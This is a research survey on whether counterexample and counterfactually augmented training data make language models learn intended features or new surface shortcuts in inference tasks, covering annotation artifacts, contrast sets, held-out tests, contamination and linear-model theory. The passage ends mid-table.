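# Does Counterexample Data Teach Models to Judge Truth or Only New Surface Cues?

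## What counterexample data is meant to teach, and how it can fail

A language model that learns a task from labelled examples can learn to rely on anything in the text that predicts the labels, including cues that have little to do with the task. A *shortcut* is a surface cue that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. The *intended feature* is the property the label should depend on. *Counterexample data* consists of training examples in which a known shortcut gives the wrong answer. Researchers add it hoping that the model will stop relying on the shortcut and learn the intended feature. But the procedure used to produce the counterexamples can introduce cues of its own.

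Much of the research concerns natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding how one sentence, the hypothesis, stands to another, the premise. The premise may entail the hypothesis, contradict it, or do neither, in which case the label is "neutral". Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, introduced the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which holds about 570,000 such pairs. Crowd workers saw the caption of a photograph, without the photograph, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the scene, one that might be true, and one definitely false. The instructions included an example for the premise "Two dogs are running through a field":

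- Entailment: "There are animals outdoors."
- Neutral: "Some puppies are running to catch a stick."
- Contradiction: "The pets are sitting on a couch."

The contradiction depends on a convention that both sentences describe the same scene. Without it, there could be dogs in a field and other pets on a couch, and the right label would be neutral. Workers seem to have applied the convention fairly consistently. When Bowman and colleagues collected four more labels for about a tenth of the pairs, at least three of the five labels agreed for 98% of them. Most individual labels are therefore sound, and the problem with the data is its overall distribution.

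### Shortcuts in inference data

An NLI label describes a relation between two sentences, so a classifier that reads only the hypothesis should do no better than one that always picks the most common label. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) tested this by training such a classifier on each of ten NLI datasets. It got 69% of test pairs right on SNLI, compared with 34% for always picking the most common label, and it clearly beat that baseline on six of the ten datasets. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) independently reached 67% on SNLI with a simple classifier that counts words and word pairs. They reached about 53% on MultiNLI, a similar corpus with premises from fiction, letters and other genres. They call the patterns responsible *annotation artifacts*,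 meaning regularities that come from the way people wrote the data.

A worker who has to contradict a caption quickly can negate it or say that its subject is asleep, so "Nobody", "no" and "sleeping" are associated with contradiction. In Poliak and colleagues' word counts, all 52 occurrences of "Nobody" were in contradictions. Purpose clauses and adjectives such as "sad" are associated with neutral, and generic words such as "animal" with entailment. Gururangan and colleagues suspect that the instructions primed the workers, since the dog example contains "animals", "outdoors" and a purpose clause. Even the most predictive words are rare, so a hypothesis-only classifier has to rely on many cues.

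A hypothesis-only classifier can show that a shortcut exists, but not that a model that reads both sentences uses it. Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into pairs that their hypothesis-only classifier got right and pairs that it got wrong. Three leading NLI models of the time scored 92% to 93% on the first group and 69% to 73% on the second. The gap is consistent with heavy reliance on artifacts, although pairs without a give-away word may also require harder inferences. Some successes without the premise are also legitimate. Poliak and colleagues note that a classifier can guess from word meaning alone that experts are sentient and a campaign is not.

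Language models also leave artifacts when they write the data. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral essentially the same instructions that SNLI's workers had received. A hypothesis-only classifier built on BERT, an early pretrained language model, then scored between 86% and 96% on the machine-written datasets, compared with 72% on SNLI. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times. This matters for counterexamples because language models now write many of them.

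Another shortcut is to predict entailment whenever every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. A hypothesis-only test cannot reveal this shortcut because it depends on both sentences. The label in such cases is usually entailment, because workers often wrote entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise. Gururangan and colleagues found that in SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses used only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. The rule fails when word order matters. For example, "the lawyer saw the actor" does not entail "the actor saw the lawyer". In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) searched the MultiNLI training set and found 2,158 examples that support the overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. They built HANS, a challenge set of sentence pairs on which the rule fails, to test whether models follow it.

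Larger language models already have shortcuts from pretraining. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, studied one based on word frequency. Specific words tend to be rarer than general ones, and a specific statement often entails a general one, as "sprint" entails "run". A model can guess the direction of an entailment from frequency alone. The three models in the study were 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to wrongly affirm an entailment when the premise used the rarer expression. According to *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025), fine-tuning on NLI datasets makes models rely more on frequency, because the datasets contain the same pattern.

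### Sensitivity and invariance

Two kinds of added data address two different faults. The first fault is too little *sensitivity*, which means changing the answer when a relevant feature of the input changes. For example, a model that answers "contradiction" whenever the input contains a negation will keep that answer even when the relation between the sentences changes. Counterexamples are the usual remedy. Some are made from templates, which are fixed sentence frames with slots to fill. Others are *counterfactually augmented data* (CAD), which people or models make by minimally editing an existing example so that its correct label changes. For instance, replacing "outdoors" with "indoors" in "There are animals outdoors" turns an entailment into a contradiction.

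*Invariance* means giving the same answer when only irrelevant features change. *Paraphrase data* is meant to teach it, using reworded copies of an example that keep its meaning and its label, such as "Some animals are outside". NLI models can lack this invariance. In *Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions* (Arakelyan, Liu and Augenstein, 2024), small changes of wording that preserved meaning lowered the models' performance by an average of 12.9% on the kind of data they had trained on and 23.7% on other data.

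Paraphrases and label-changing edits address different problems. A paraphrase of "Nobody is outside" will probably still contain a negation and will still carry the label "contradiction", so paraphrasing leaves the shortcut from negation to contradiction intact. Invariance and sensitivity can also each be achieved trivially if tested alone. A model that gives one answer to everything is perfectly invariant, and a model that reverses its answer after any edit will look sensitive on a set of label-changing edits. Good evidence needs both edits that preserve the label and edits that change it. *Contrast sets*, which group a test item with small edits that usually change its label, mainly test sensitivity.

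### Three meanings of "judging truth"

The word "truth" covers at least three different things that counterexample data can be meant to teach, and data that teaches one of them may be wrong for another.

The target in NLI and, more strictly, in logic is *whether a hypothesis follows from a premise*. A valid argument can have a false conclusion. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) gives the example "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; therefore some dogs are cats". An invalid argument can also have a true conclusion, as in "No dogs are cats; no canines are cats; therefore some dogs are canines". NLI is looser, since SNLI's workers could use what they knew about the world, but the correct label still depends on how the hypothesis relates to the premise.

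In automated fact-checking, the goal is to judge whether evidence supports a claim. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) presents 185,445 claims that annotators labelled as supported by Wikipedia, refuted by it, or lacking enough information there. The annotators had to decide whether the selected sentences alone gave strong reason to believe or disbelieve the claim. For example, if the evidence for "Shakira is Canadian" is a sentence describing her as a Colombian singer, the guidelines call for the label "not enough information". A person can hold two citizenships, and annotators were not supposed to use their own knowledge of the world.

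*Whether a claim is true of the world* does not depend on any supplied text. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, counts a claim as true only if it is literally true of the real world. A claim that holds only within a belief system, such as astrology, counts as false. Researchers also target this kind of truth when they train models against *sycophancy*, which is agreeing with the user whether or not the user is right.

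Models confuse these targets. McKenna and colleagues tested whether language models answer "entailment" because they already believe the hypothesis, regardless of the premise. For example, "George Bush resided in Texas" does not entail that he is a politician from Texas, but the conclusion is familiar. The three models tested were 1.9 to 2.2 times as likely to wrongly affirm an entailment when they had separately judged the hypothesis true. Bertolazzi and colleagues found a similar effect in newer models. Without written reasoning, Qwen2.5-32B recognised every valid argument with a true conclusion but only 61% of those with a false one. Step-by-step reasoning raised the 61% to 93%, so the confusion depends a good deal on how the model reaches its answer.

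The confusion between support and factual truth also affects the labels. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, define the two criteria formally. Let R be a reference answer and c a claim in a model's response. Under a support criterion, the response fails if it contains any c that R does not entail. Under a factual criterion, it fails only if some c contradicts R or is a false specific factual claim. A response that adds a true detail missing from the reference therefore fails the support criterion but can pass the factual one.

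This matters in practice. Valjakka and colleagues had people label responses for factual correctness and then compared automatic judges with those labels. On 300 responses written by Llama-3-8B, an NLI model that checked whether the reference entailed the response wrongly flagged 155 and missed one bad response. GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 110 when prompted to judge support and 20 when prompted to judge factual correctness, although its misses rose from one to 13. Claude Opus 4.7's false alarms fell only from 27 to 17, so it had apparently interpreted the support prompt more loosely.

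The same property can therefore be an intended feature in one task and a shortcut in another. In a truthfulness task, the model must judge whether the hypothesis is true of the world, but in a test of logical validity, its truth is a misleading cue. Counterexamples that teach a model to ignore whether the hypothesis is true may improve its inference but leave its truthfulness unchanged, or even harm it.

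### Three possible outcomes

Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020), in *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?*, point out that unlearning a weak feature and learning a strong one are separate events, and that a model may also switch from one weak feature to another. So even when the target is settled and the counterexamples are labeled correctly, training can end in at least three ways: the model adopts the intended feature, drops the old shortcut without learning a better feature, or adopts a new shortcut from the counterexamples.

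In an invented example, every hypothesis containing "not" in an NLI training set contradicts its premise, so a model learns to answer "contradiction" whenever "not" appears. To correct this, researchers add several thousand hypotheses that contain "not" but follow from their premises. A script writes these hypotheses, and each begins "It is not the case that". The table shows how the model might then answer for the premise "Two dogs are running through a field".

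| Hypothesis | Correct label | Model with the intended feature | Model that only lost the old shortcut | Model with a new shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dogs are not running. | contradiction | contradiction | a guess | contradiction |
| It is not the case that the dogs are asleep. | entailment | entailment | a guess | entailment |
| The dogs are not asleep. | entailment | entailment | a guess | contradiction (wrong) |
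| It is not the case that the dogs are running. | contradiction | contradiction | a guess | entailment (wrong) |

The model with the new shortcut has learned that "It is not the case that" signals entailment and that any other "not" signals contradiction. This rule and the intended feature both fit every example containing "not" in the enlarged training set, so training accuracy can't distinguish them. Fresh test data from the same two sources can't either, because the original corpus contains only negations like "The dogs are not running" and the script produces only entailed sentences in its fixed frame. The two models differ on "The dogs are not asleep", a negation outside the frame that the premise entails, and on a sentence inside the frame that the premise contradicts.

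A model that has only lost the old shortcut is easier to detect. It may do worse than before on ordinary contradictions, since "not" was a useful cue for them. Jha and colleagues give a reason to expect this outcome. They distinguish counterexamples that have the shortcut without the intended feature from those that have the intended feature without the shortcut. For word overlap, the first kind are pairs with many shared words and no entailment, which a template can produce in any number. The second kind are entailments with few shared words, which a person probably has to write. In their reading, most applied work uses the first kind, which is easier to produce. A model can learn from those examples where a cue fails, but much less about what should replace it.

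Counterexamples in real datasets can also support a new shortcut. McCoy and colleagues found that 133 of the 261 MultiNLI examples that contradict the overlap rule have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could keep the overlap rule and add an exception for negated premises, which would handle about half of these counterexamples without using sentence structure.

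Deleting the offending examples has a similar problem. Gururangan and colleagues considered removing every contradiction that contains "no". The word would then appear mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, and its absence from contradictions would become an artifact. They suggest balancing such cues across the labels instead. In the invented example, that would mean writing "It is not the case that" sentences with every label, and entailed negations in other forms. Someone has to notice a cue before they can balance it, so unnoticed cues stay in the data.

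## Tests that separate a learned rule from a learned cue

In the invented negation example, the intended rule and the new shortcut fit the training data equally well, so only examples unlike that data can distinguish them. Researchers mainly get such examples by editing test items so that the correct answer changes, or by keeping certain wordings and cases out of training.

### Contrast sets

An ordinary test set usually has the same gaps as the training data, because the same people wrote both. Filling every gap is impossible, so *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposes filling only the gaps around individual test items. The people who built a dataset list the phenomena it should cover, then draw items from the test set and edit them to test those phenomena. Each edit should be small, so that any artifacts in the item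 survive, but it should normally change the correct label. If a sentence correctly describes a picture of two dogs, changing "dogs" to "cats" makes it false. In "We ate spaghetti with forks", changing "forks" to "meatballs" makes the last phrase describe the spaghetti instead of the eating.

Most edits took one to three minutes, but those for sentence parsing took about fifteen. Gardner and colleagues advise against checking a model's answers while editing, because this would bias the edits towards that model's quirks.

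Let x be a test item and d a measure of distance between inputs. The *local decision boundary* around x is the set {(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε}, which contains every input close to x with its correct label y′. A contrast set C(x) is any sample from this set, usually chosen so that y′ differs from the label of x. *Contrast consistency* is the share of contrast sets in which the model labels every member correctly, including the original item. Text has no obvious distance measure, so in practice an expert judges which edits are small and which are worth making.

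Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten datasets and tested a model at or near the state of the art on each. The first two score columns show accuracy, or a related measure for some tasks, in percent.

| Dataset | Task | Original test | Contrast sets | Contrast consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLVR2 | Is a sentence true of two images? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| IMDb | Is a film review positive? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
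| MATRES | Which event came first? | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| UD English | Which word does a phrase attach to? | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
| PERSPECTRUM | Does an argument support a claim? | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| DROP | Reading with counting and arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Quoref | Reading with pronouns to resolve | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| ROPES | Applying a passage to a new situation | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
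| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| MC-TACO | Common sense about time | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

The model's scores fell by 5 to 26 points on the edited items. The consistency figures are not comparable across datasets, since a BoolQ set has about five edits and an IMDb set has one. The edited items might also be harder, so for four of the datasets, team members answered items that others had edited. Their scores fell by 0.4 points on IMDb and 6.8 on Quoref, where the model's fell by 15.1. Added difficulty may explain part of the Quoref drop, but it explains little of the IMDb drop.

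Gardner and colleagues say that contrast sets have "solely negative predictive power". A failure shows that the model departs from the correct decision boundary near an item, but a success shows only that it handled the few edits someone thought to make. Later tests based on rewording have the same limit. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) calls a question "reliable" for a model that answers it correctly in every formulation tested, and notes that the model may still fail on other formulations.

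Gardner and colleagues also kept their contrast sets out of training, reasoning that such examples could give a model additional simple rules to exploit. Researchers who train models on counterexamples take that risk.

### Testing invariance and sensitivity together

Suppose each pair in a test contains a yes-or-no question and an edited version with the opposite answer. A model that ignores the edited word gives the same answer to both, so it gets exactly one right. Its accuracy is 50%, and its contrast consistency, the share of pairs in which it gets both right, is 0%. Random guessing would also give 50% accuracy, but its consistency would be 25%. Consistency near zero therefore suggests that a model is ignoring the edit rather than guessing.

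More generally, a model with accuracy p over such pairs has a consistency between 2p − 1 and p. At 80% accuracy, if every error falls in a different pair, 40% of pairs contain an error and consistency is 60%. If the errors come two to a pair, only 20% of pairs contain errors and consistency is 80%. A model that misses the edit makes one error per pair, as in the first case.

The parser in the table was right on 64.7% of original items and 46.0% of edited ones. It got both items right in 17.3% of pairs, compared with about 30% if its successes on the two had been independent and a lowest possible figure of about 11%. Gardner and colleagues conclude that the parser almost never changed its answer in response to the content of the phrase. In effect, it had a fixed preference for attaching "with" to one of the preceding words.

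Adding a paraphrase to each pair exposes trivial strategies that would pass if only one kind of test were used. The table below gives expected results for families of three items: an original, a paraphrase with the same yes-or-no answer, and an edit that reverses the answer.

| Strategy | Same answer to the paraphrase | Different answer to the edit | All three right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always give one answer | 100% | 0% | 0% |
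| Reverse the answer after any change | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 12.5% |
| Use the intended feature | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Real models can also be more consistent across rewordings than is warranted. In one comparison in *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), which tests whether models can stand in for survey respondents, people gave the same answer to paraphrased questions about 85% of the time, while eight of the nine models did so every time. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) gives examples of a small model, Qwen3-8B, answering a problem wrongly while its answers to altered versions remained highly consistent. Researchers therefore need to score correctness as well as consistency.

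Even on a combined test, a model might learn to recognise the type of edit. If every label-changing edit inserts "not" and no paraphrase does, a model can pass the whole test by reversing its answer whenever "not" appears. Adding edits that insert "not" without changing the answer fixes this.

Gu and Chen (2026) ran such a test in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, using 350 families of questions, each with a base question and four reformulations. For example, a base question may state that if it is raining then the ground is wet, and that it is raining, then ask whether the ground is wet. One reformulation asks whether the ground is *not* wet, which reverses the answer. Another asks whether it is *not* the case that the ground is *not* wet, which restores it. A third replaces the rule with its contrapositive (if the ground is not wet, it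 is not raining), and a fourth changes only the wording.

Without extended reasoning, GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly, but it got every version of a question right in only 60.3% of families. It answered 98.7% of the simple rewordings and 94.6% of the reversals correctly, so a test of either kind alone would have made it look nearly perfect. Its score fell to 84.6% on double negation and 72.4% on contrapositives, which both add negations without changing the answer. This suggests that some combinations of negation words still mislead the model.

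With extended reasoning, the model's family consistency rose to 85.4%, and the reasoning model o4-mini reached 96.9%. The larger GPT-5.4 scored 86.6% with and without reasoning. Reasoning helped GPT-5.4 greatly with nested negations, but on questions about "all" and "some" it began answering "Cannot be determined" when the answer did follow. Gu and Chen generated their questions from templates, so even a score of 96.9% is weak evidence of how well a model handles negation in ordinary prose.

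Language models can now write contrast sets too. In 2020, Gardner and colleagues saw little promise in automating this work, because a program that changes the correct answer must usually be able to do the task already. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) uses a model to minimally rewrite multiple-choice questions so that a different option becomes correct. This is much cheaper, but the items may be easy for the model that wrote them. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026) tests whether classifiers of mixed Hindi and English text can distinguish using a slur from mentioning or condemning it. Simple classifiers scored between 0.68 and 0.93 and got both items right in no more than 82% of minimal pairs. A leading language model scored 100%, but it had also written the items.

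### A ladder of held-out tests

Tests with held-out phrasings can show how far a learned rule extends because they move away from the training data by degrees, while a contrast set stays close to existing test items. In the invented example, a script added entailed hypotheses that all begin "It is not the case that". The table shows five tests of a model trained on these hypotheses. The premise is "Two dogs are running through a field" in every row except the first, which uses "A man is playing a guitar", and the fourth, which uses a premise from the other corpus.

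| Held-out test | Example | What a pass rules out | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| New words in a known template | "It is not the case that the man is asleep." (entailment) | Memorised sentences | A rule tied to the template |
| New template | "It is false that the dogs are asleep." (entailment) | A rule tied to the exact words of the old template | A rule about denials that open a sentence |
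| New construction | "Neither dog is asleep." (entailment) | A rule tied to the position of the denial | A rule that any negation means entailment |
| New dataset | Negated hypotheses from another corpus | A rule tied to the script's vocabulary and subject matter | A shortcut that both corpora share |
| Withheld opposite cases | "It is not the case that the dogs are running." (contradiction) | A rule that the template means entailment | A rule that combines the template with another cue |

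The first three examples are all entailments, which would be a serious fault in a real test. A model that had replaced "negation means contradiction" with "negation means entailment" would pass all three. Each test therefore needs examples with every label. Researchers should also report scores on ordinary examples, since a model may improve on negated entailments while getting worse on negated contradictions.

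Testing a model on a new dataset may not expose a shortcut, even though much else changes, because the shortcut may work there too. SNLI and MultiNLI both contain annotation artifacts, so a model could carry a shortcut from one to the other and appear to generalise.

The withheld opposite cases are the most direct test of a new shortcut, even though they are closer in form to the training data than most of the other tests. The intended rule and the shortcut must give different answers on these cases, while in the other tests they often give the same one. Some experiments with HANS, the challenge set for word overlap, similarly withhold some of its cases from training.

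Passing a test rules out only the shortcut it was designed to detect. "It is not the case that the dogs are running" shares "dogs", "are" and "running" with its premise, but the entailed examples add a new word, "asleep". A model could learn that the template means contradiction when the remaining words overlap with the premise and entailment when they don't. "It is not the case that there are animals outdoors" would expose this rule because it contradicts the premise but shares almost no words with it.

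### Whether one test predicts another

Many studies use a single new dataset to show that a model generalises. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025), Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues examined whether success on one such test predicts success on others. They fine-tuned OPT and OLMo2 language models on a few dozen to 128 examples from SNLI or MultiNLI. At intervals during training, they measured accuracy on the training task and on seven other inference datasets, including HANS.

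Scores on different tests tend to rise together simply because the model is getting better at the task. To remove that effect, Boglioni and colleagues fitted a curve f that predicts the score on each outside test from the score on the training task. For test d at checkpoint t, the residual is

e(d, t) = outside score(d, t) − f_d(training-task score at t).

A positive residual means the model did better on the outside test than expected from its ordinary performance. The correlation between the residuals of two tests shows whether models that generalise unusually well on one also tend to do so on the other.

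The correlations between test scores showed no stable pattern. The same two tests could correlate positively for one model and negatively for another, and the correlations did not grow stronger with model size. The plain scores also show that one test can mislead. After training on SNLI, the largest OPT model scored 86.0% on MultiNLI but 49.7% on PAWS, a set of sentence pairs with high word overlap, where guessing gives 50%.

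The study covers only one task, with small training sets and models of up to about 32 billion parameters. It uses ordinary fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how counterexample training generalizes. But it removes the usual reason for relying on a single outside test. A gain on HANS, for example, is evidence about word overlap in the constructions that HANS contains, and researchers have to measure any wider benefit separately.

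### Matched controls and repeated runs

Suppose a model scores 60% on a challenge set before training on counterexamples and 72% afterwards. Some of the 12-point gain may come from additional training on the task. A *matched control*, a copy of the original model trained for the same number of steps on the same number of ordinary examples, measures how much. If the control reaches 68%, the counterexamples account for only 4 of the 12 points. The control's training examples should also have the same mix of labels as the counterexamples, since a model that starts answering "entailment" more often will do better on any test made mostly of entailments.

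A model trained on template data may improve just by getting used to an unusual frame such as "It is not the case that". To control for this, researchers could train a second model on the same frame with only contradictions, where the old shortcut gives the right answer. Any advantage the first model had over the second on new constructions would come from the counterexamples, not from familiarity with the wording.

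The same training procedure can also produce quite different models when the random seed changes, because the seed sets things such as the order of the training examples. Where several rules fit the training data, the seed may decide which one a model learns, and the effect will appear mainly on held-out cases. In experiments by Boglioni and colleagues, a mid-sized OPT model trained on MultiNLI averaged 55.5% on HANS over three runs, with a spread of 7.8 points either way. If that spread is a standard deviation, the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 6.4 points. Three runs would then be too few to detect the 4-point effect in the example above, and it would take about thirty runs of each model to see it clearly.

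Scores can vary even without retraining, because language models usually sample their answers. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) compares AI systems that diagnose the causes of software failures. One system scored 62%, 69% and 76% in three runs over the same cases, while another's scores ranged from 66% to 71%, so a single run of each could have put either one ahead.

### Close variants and current models

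The best current models have very high average scores on simple tasks, but they still make mistakes on close variants. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google, tested 18 models on 544 elementary prompts, many with images. The tasks include counting the coffee mugs without steam and naming the colours of particular letters in a neon sign. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the prompts form 136 families of four. The variants in a family change the wording, objects or layout but keep the underlying logic, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026). A model passes a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on four attempts each, 16 correct answers in total.

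The top five models got between 96% and 98% of prompts right on a single try. Kelly and colleagues report that these models averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, and the weakest of the 18 models passed 18.6% of families.

If errors were random, the strict score would be even lower. A model that is right 97% of the time, independently on each attempt, would get 16 answers in a row right only about 61% of the time. The five leading models did much better than that, so their errors must be concentrated in particular families, which suggests specific weaknesses more than occasional slips. But they solved every family at least once, so they are unreliable on those families rather than completely unable to solve them.

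Not all these failures are shortcuts. Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging their position. They also kept a seed prompt only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it at least once, so the benchmark overstates how often models fail on simple questions in general. The standard is demanding for people too, and Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. Still, the results establish that even a 97% average can hide groups of closely related questions on which a model is unreliable.

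### How a test loses its value

All of these tests depend on keeping training and test data separate, which is hard to do. If researchers generate training data with the same scripts that produced a challenge set, the challenge set then tests only new words in a known template. The same can happen by accident when a training corpus contains material that resembles a public test.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) studied training items that pose a test problem in different words. They searched all the fine-tuning data and a 1% sample of the pretraining data of Olmo 3, an open language model. They found such duplicates for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic programming exercises, and for 76% of problems in CodeForces, a harder set. Standard filters mostly look for shared strings of text, and no single method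 removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

They then trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about short stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the half the model had not seen, so the held-out half was not an independent test. Training on texts that resembled MuSR items without duplicating them brought almost no gain, so the improvement did not come from familiarity with the subject. At the duplication rate the researchers estimated for real training data, about 4 items in 10,000, accuracy on unseen items still rose by 10 to 11 points.

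The gains mostly did not extend to related benchmarks, so Spiesberger and colleagues call the generalisation "shallow". The evidence for this limit is weaker than the evidence for the gains. For MuSR, the related benchmark was so hard that Olmo 3 scored near chance, so a moderate improvement in reasoning might not have changed its score. The size of the effect also varied between benchmarks.

Older challenge sets are especially likely to be in a model's pretraining data. HANS has been public since 2019, and Boglioni and colleagues could not determine in most cases whether their models had been pretrained on the test sets. A high score on HANS from a recent model is therefore weaker evidence than the same score would have been in 2019. One precaution is to keep test items private, and Rojas reports that Google does this for 432 of the 544 prompts in Humanity's First Exam. Researchers who make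 their own counterexamples can also write the opposite cases only after they have finalized the training data.

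## What theory says counterexamples can guarantee

Tests rule out shortcuts one at a time, but researchers can use a mathematical model to find conditions under which counterexamples are certain to remove a classifier's reliance on a shortcut, though only for data that meets those conditions. The simplest such model represents a text as a list of numbers and an edit as a shift in some of them.

### Editing every robust feature

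Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, divide the features of a text into two groups. *Robust features*, r, have the same relation to the label in training and in use, so they stand for the intended feature. *Spurious features*, s, have a relation to the label that can change, so they stand for shortcuts. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and both groups of features follow normal distributions whose centres depend on it:

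r | y ~ N(yμ_r, I) and s | y ~ N(yμ_s, I)

Positive examples therefore cluster around the point (μ_r, μ_s) and negative examples around the opposite point. In this version, every feature has a variance of 1 within each class.

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Least-squares training picks the weights w that minimise the average squared difference between this sum and the label. With unlimited data, the solution is

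w = Cov(x, x)⁻¹ Cov(x, y), where x = (r, s).

If μ_r and μ_s both have length 1, the weights are (μ_r/3, μ_s/3). The classifier relies on both groups of features equally because nothing in the data distinguishes them. A classifier that ignored the spurious features would have the weights (μ_r/2, 0), which Joshi and He call the invariant solution.

To make a counterexample, an editor adds an *edit vector* to an example with label y and gives the result the label −y. The ideal edit vector, (−2yμ_r, 0), moves the robust features from the centre of one class to the centre of the other and leaves the spurious features unchanged. An original positive example has spurious features near μ_s, and its edited copy has the same ones with a negative label. Over all such pairs, the spurious features have no correlation with the label or with the robust features, so least squares gives them a weight of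 zero, and the solution is exactly (μ_r/2, 0).

The main theoretical argument for counterfactually augmented data is that the person editing the examples needs to know which features determine the label, but doesn't need to know what the shortcuts are.

### Editing only some of them

Suppose the robust features fall into two groups, r1 and r2, and editors change only r1. Each value of r2 then appears with both labels, just as the spurious features do, so least squares also gives r2 a weight of zero. Joshi and He illustrate this with the hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something". Changing "eating" to "drinking" turns an entailment into a contradiction. A classifier trained on such pairs learns to rely on the verb and may ignore the number, and so miss the contradiction if "two" became "three".

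Their Proposition 1 compares incomplete edits with no edits at all. The error is the average squared gap between a classifier's output and that of the invariant solution, on test data where the spurious features are pure noise. Without counterexamples, the error is 1/6. Let a be the share of the robust signal that the editors change, which equals the squared length of μ_r1 because μ_r has length 1. According to the proposition, incomplete edits lead to a larger error than no edits if a is below about 0.767.

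The correct threshold is 0.5. The published proof treats r1 and r2 as uncorrelated in the test data, but both depend on the label, so under the paper's own assumptions they are correlated. Including that correlation gives an error of

(1 − a) / (2(1 + a)),

which is greater than 1/6 exactly when a is less than 1/2. The qualitative conclusion survives, but incomplete editing is less harmful than the published bound implies.

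The table shows an example with two robust features (means 0.6 and 0.8) and one spurious feature (mean 1). The last three columns give the accuracy that the same assumptions imply when the spurious feature predicts the label as it did in training, when it is noise, and when its relation to the label reverses.

| Features edited | Weights (robust 1, robust 2, spurious) | Error | Shortcut works | Shortcut is noise | Shortcut reverses |
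|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20, 0.27, 0.33 | 0.167 | 92.1% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| Both robust features | 0.30, 0.40, 0 | 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Robust 1 only (a = 0.36) | 0.44, 0, 0 | 0.235 | 72.6% | 72.6% | 72.6% |
| Robust 2 only (a = 0.64) | 0, 0.49, 0 | 0.110 | 78.8% | 78.8% | 78.8% |

When the shortcut is noise, editing only the weaker feature is worse than making no edits, while editing only the stronger one is better. The published formula would give edits to the stronger feature an error of 0.250 and class them as harmful too. But if the shortcut reverses, even the worse set of edits beats no edits by more than 20 points. So the value of incomplete edits depends partly on how badly the shortcut fails in use, which the proposition fixes in advance. All three sets of edits also lower accuracy on data like the original training set, where the shortcut helped.

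### Why classifiers use shortcuts at all

In Joshi and He's model, the label produces the features, as when a reviewer's opinion shapes what they write. *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020) also considers the opposite direction, in which the text determines the label, as when an annotator reads a review and rates it. In its model, a hidden common cause influences a causal feature x1 and a non-causal feature x2, and only x1 affects the label. If x1 is measured without error, a linear classifier gives x2 no weight, even though x2 is correlated with the label.

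This changes if the classifier observes x1 with some error, because x2 then supplies part of the missing information. For example, if every coefficient and variance in the model is 1, the weights on x1 and x2 are 1 and 0 without measurement error. Error with a variance of 1 changes them to 0.6 and 0.2, and as the error grows they approach 0 and 0.5. The words of a review are observed without error, but Kaushik and colleagues argue that an imperfectly learned representation of the text has a similar effect. A film's genre, for instance, is useful to a model that is poor at recognising sentiment. Editing x1 independently of x2 removes the correlation between them, so x2 adds no information even if the classifier still observes x1 imperfectly.

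If this account is right, the words that editors change should behave like causal features. Kaushik and colleagues tested this by replacing words in the training data with random ones. Replacing the edited words should make a model rely more on shortcuts and do worse on data from other sources. Replacing the remaining words should lower accuracy on data similar to the training data, but reduce accuracy on other sources less, or even improve it.

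They trained sentiment classifiers on about 1,700 film reviews and tested them on other film reviews and on Yelp reviews of businesses. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy after they replaced all words of one kind.

| Model | Words replaced | Film reviews | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
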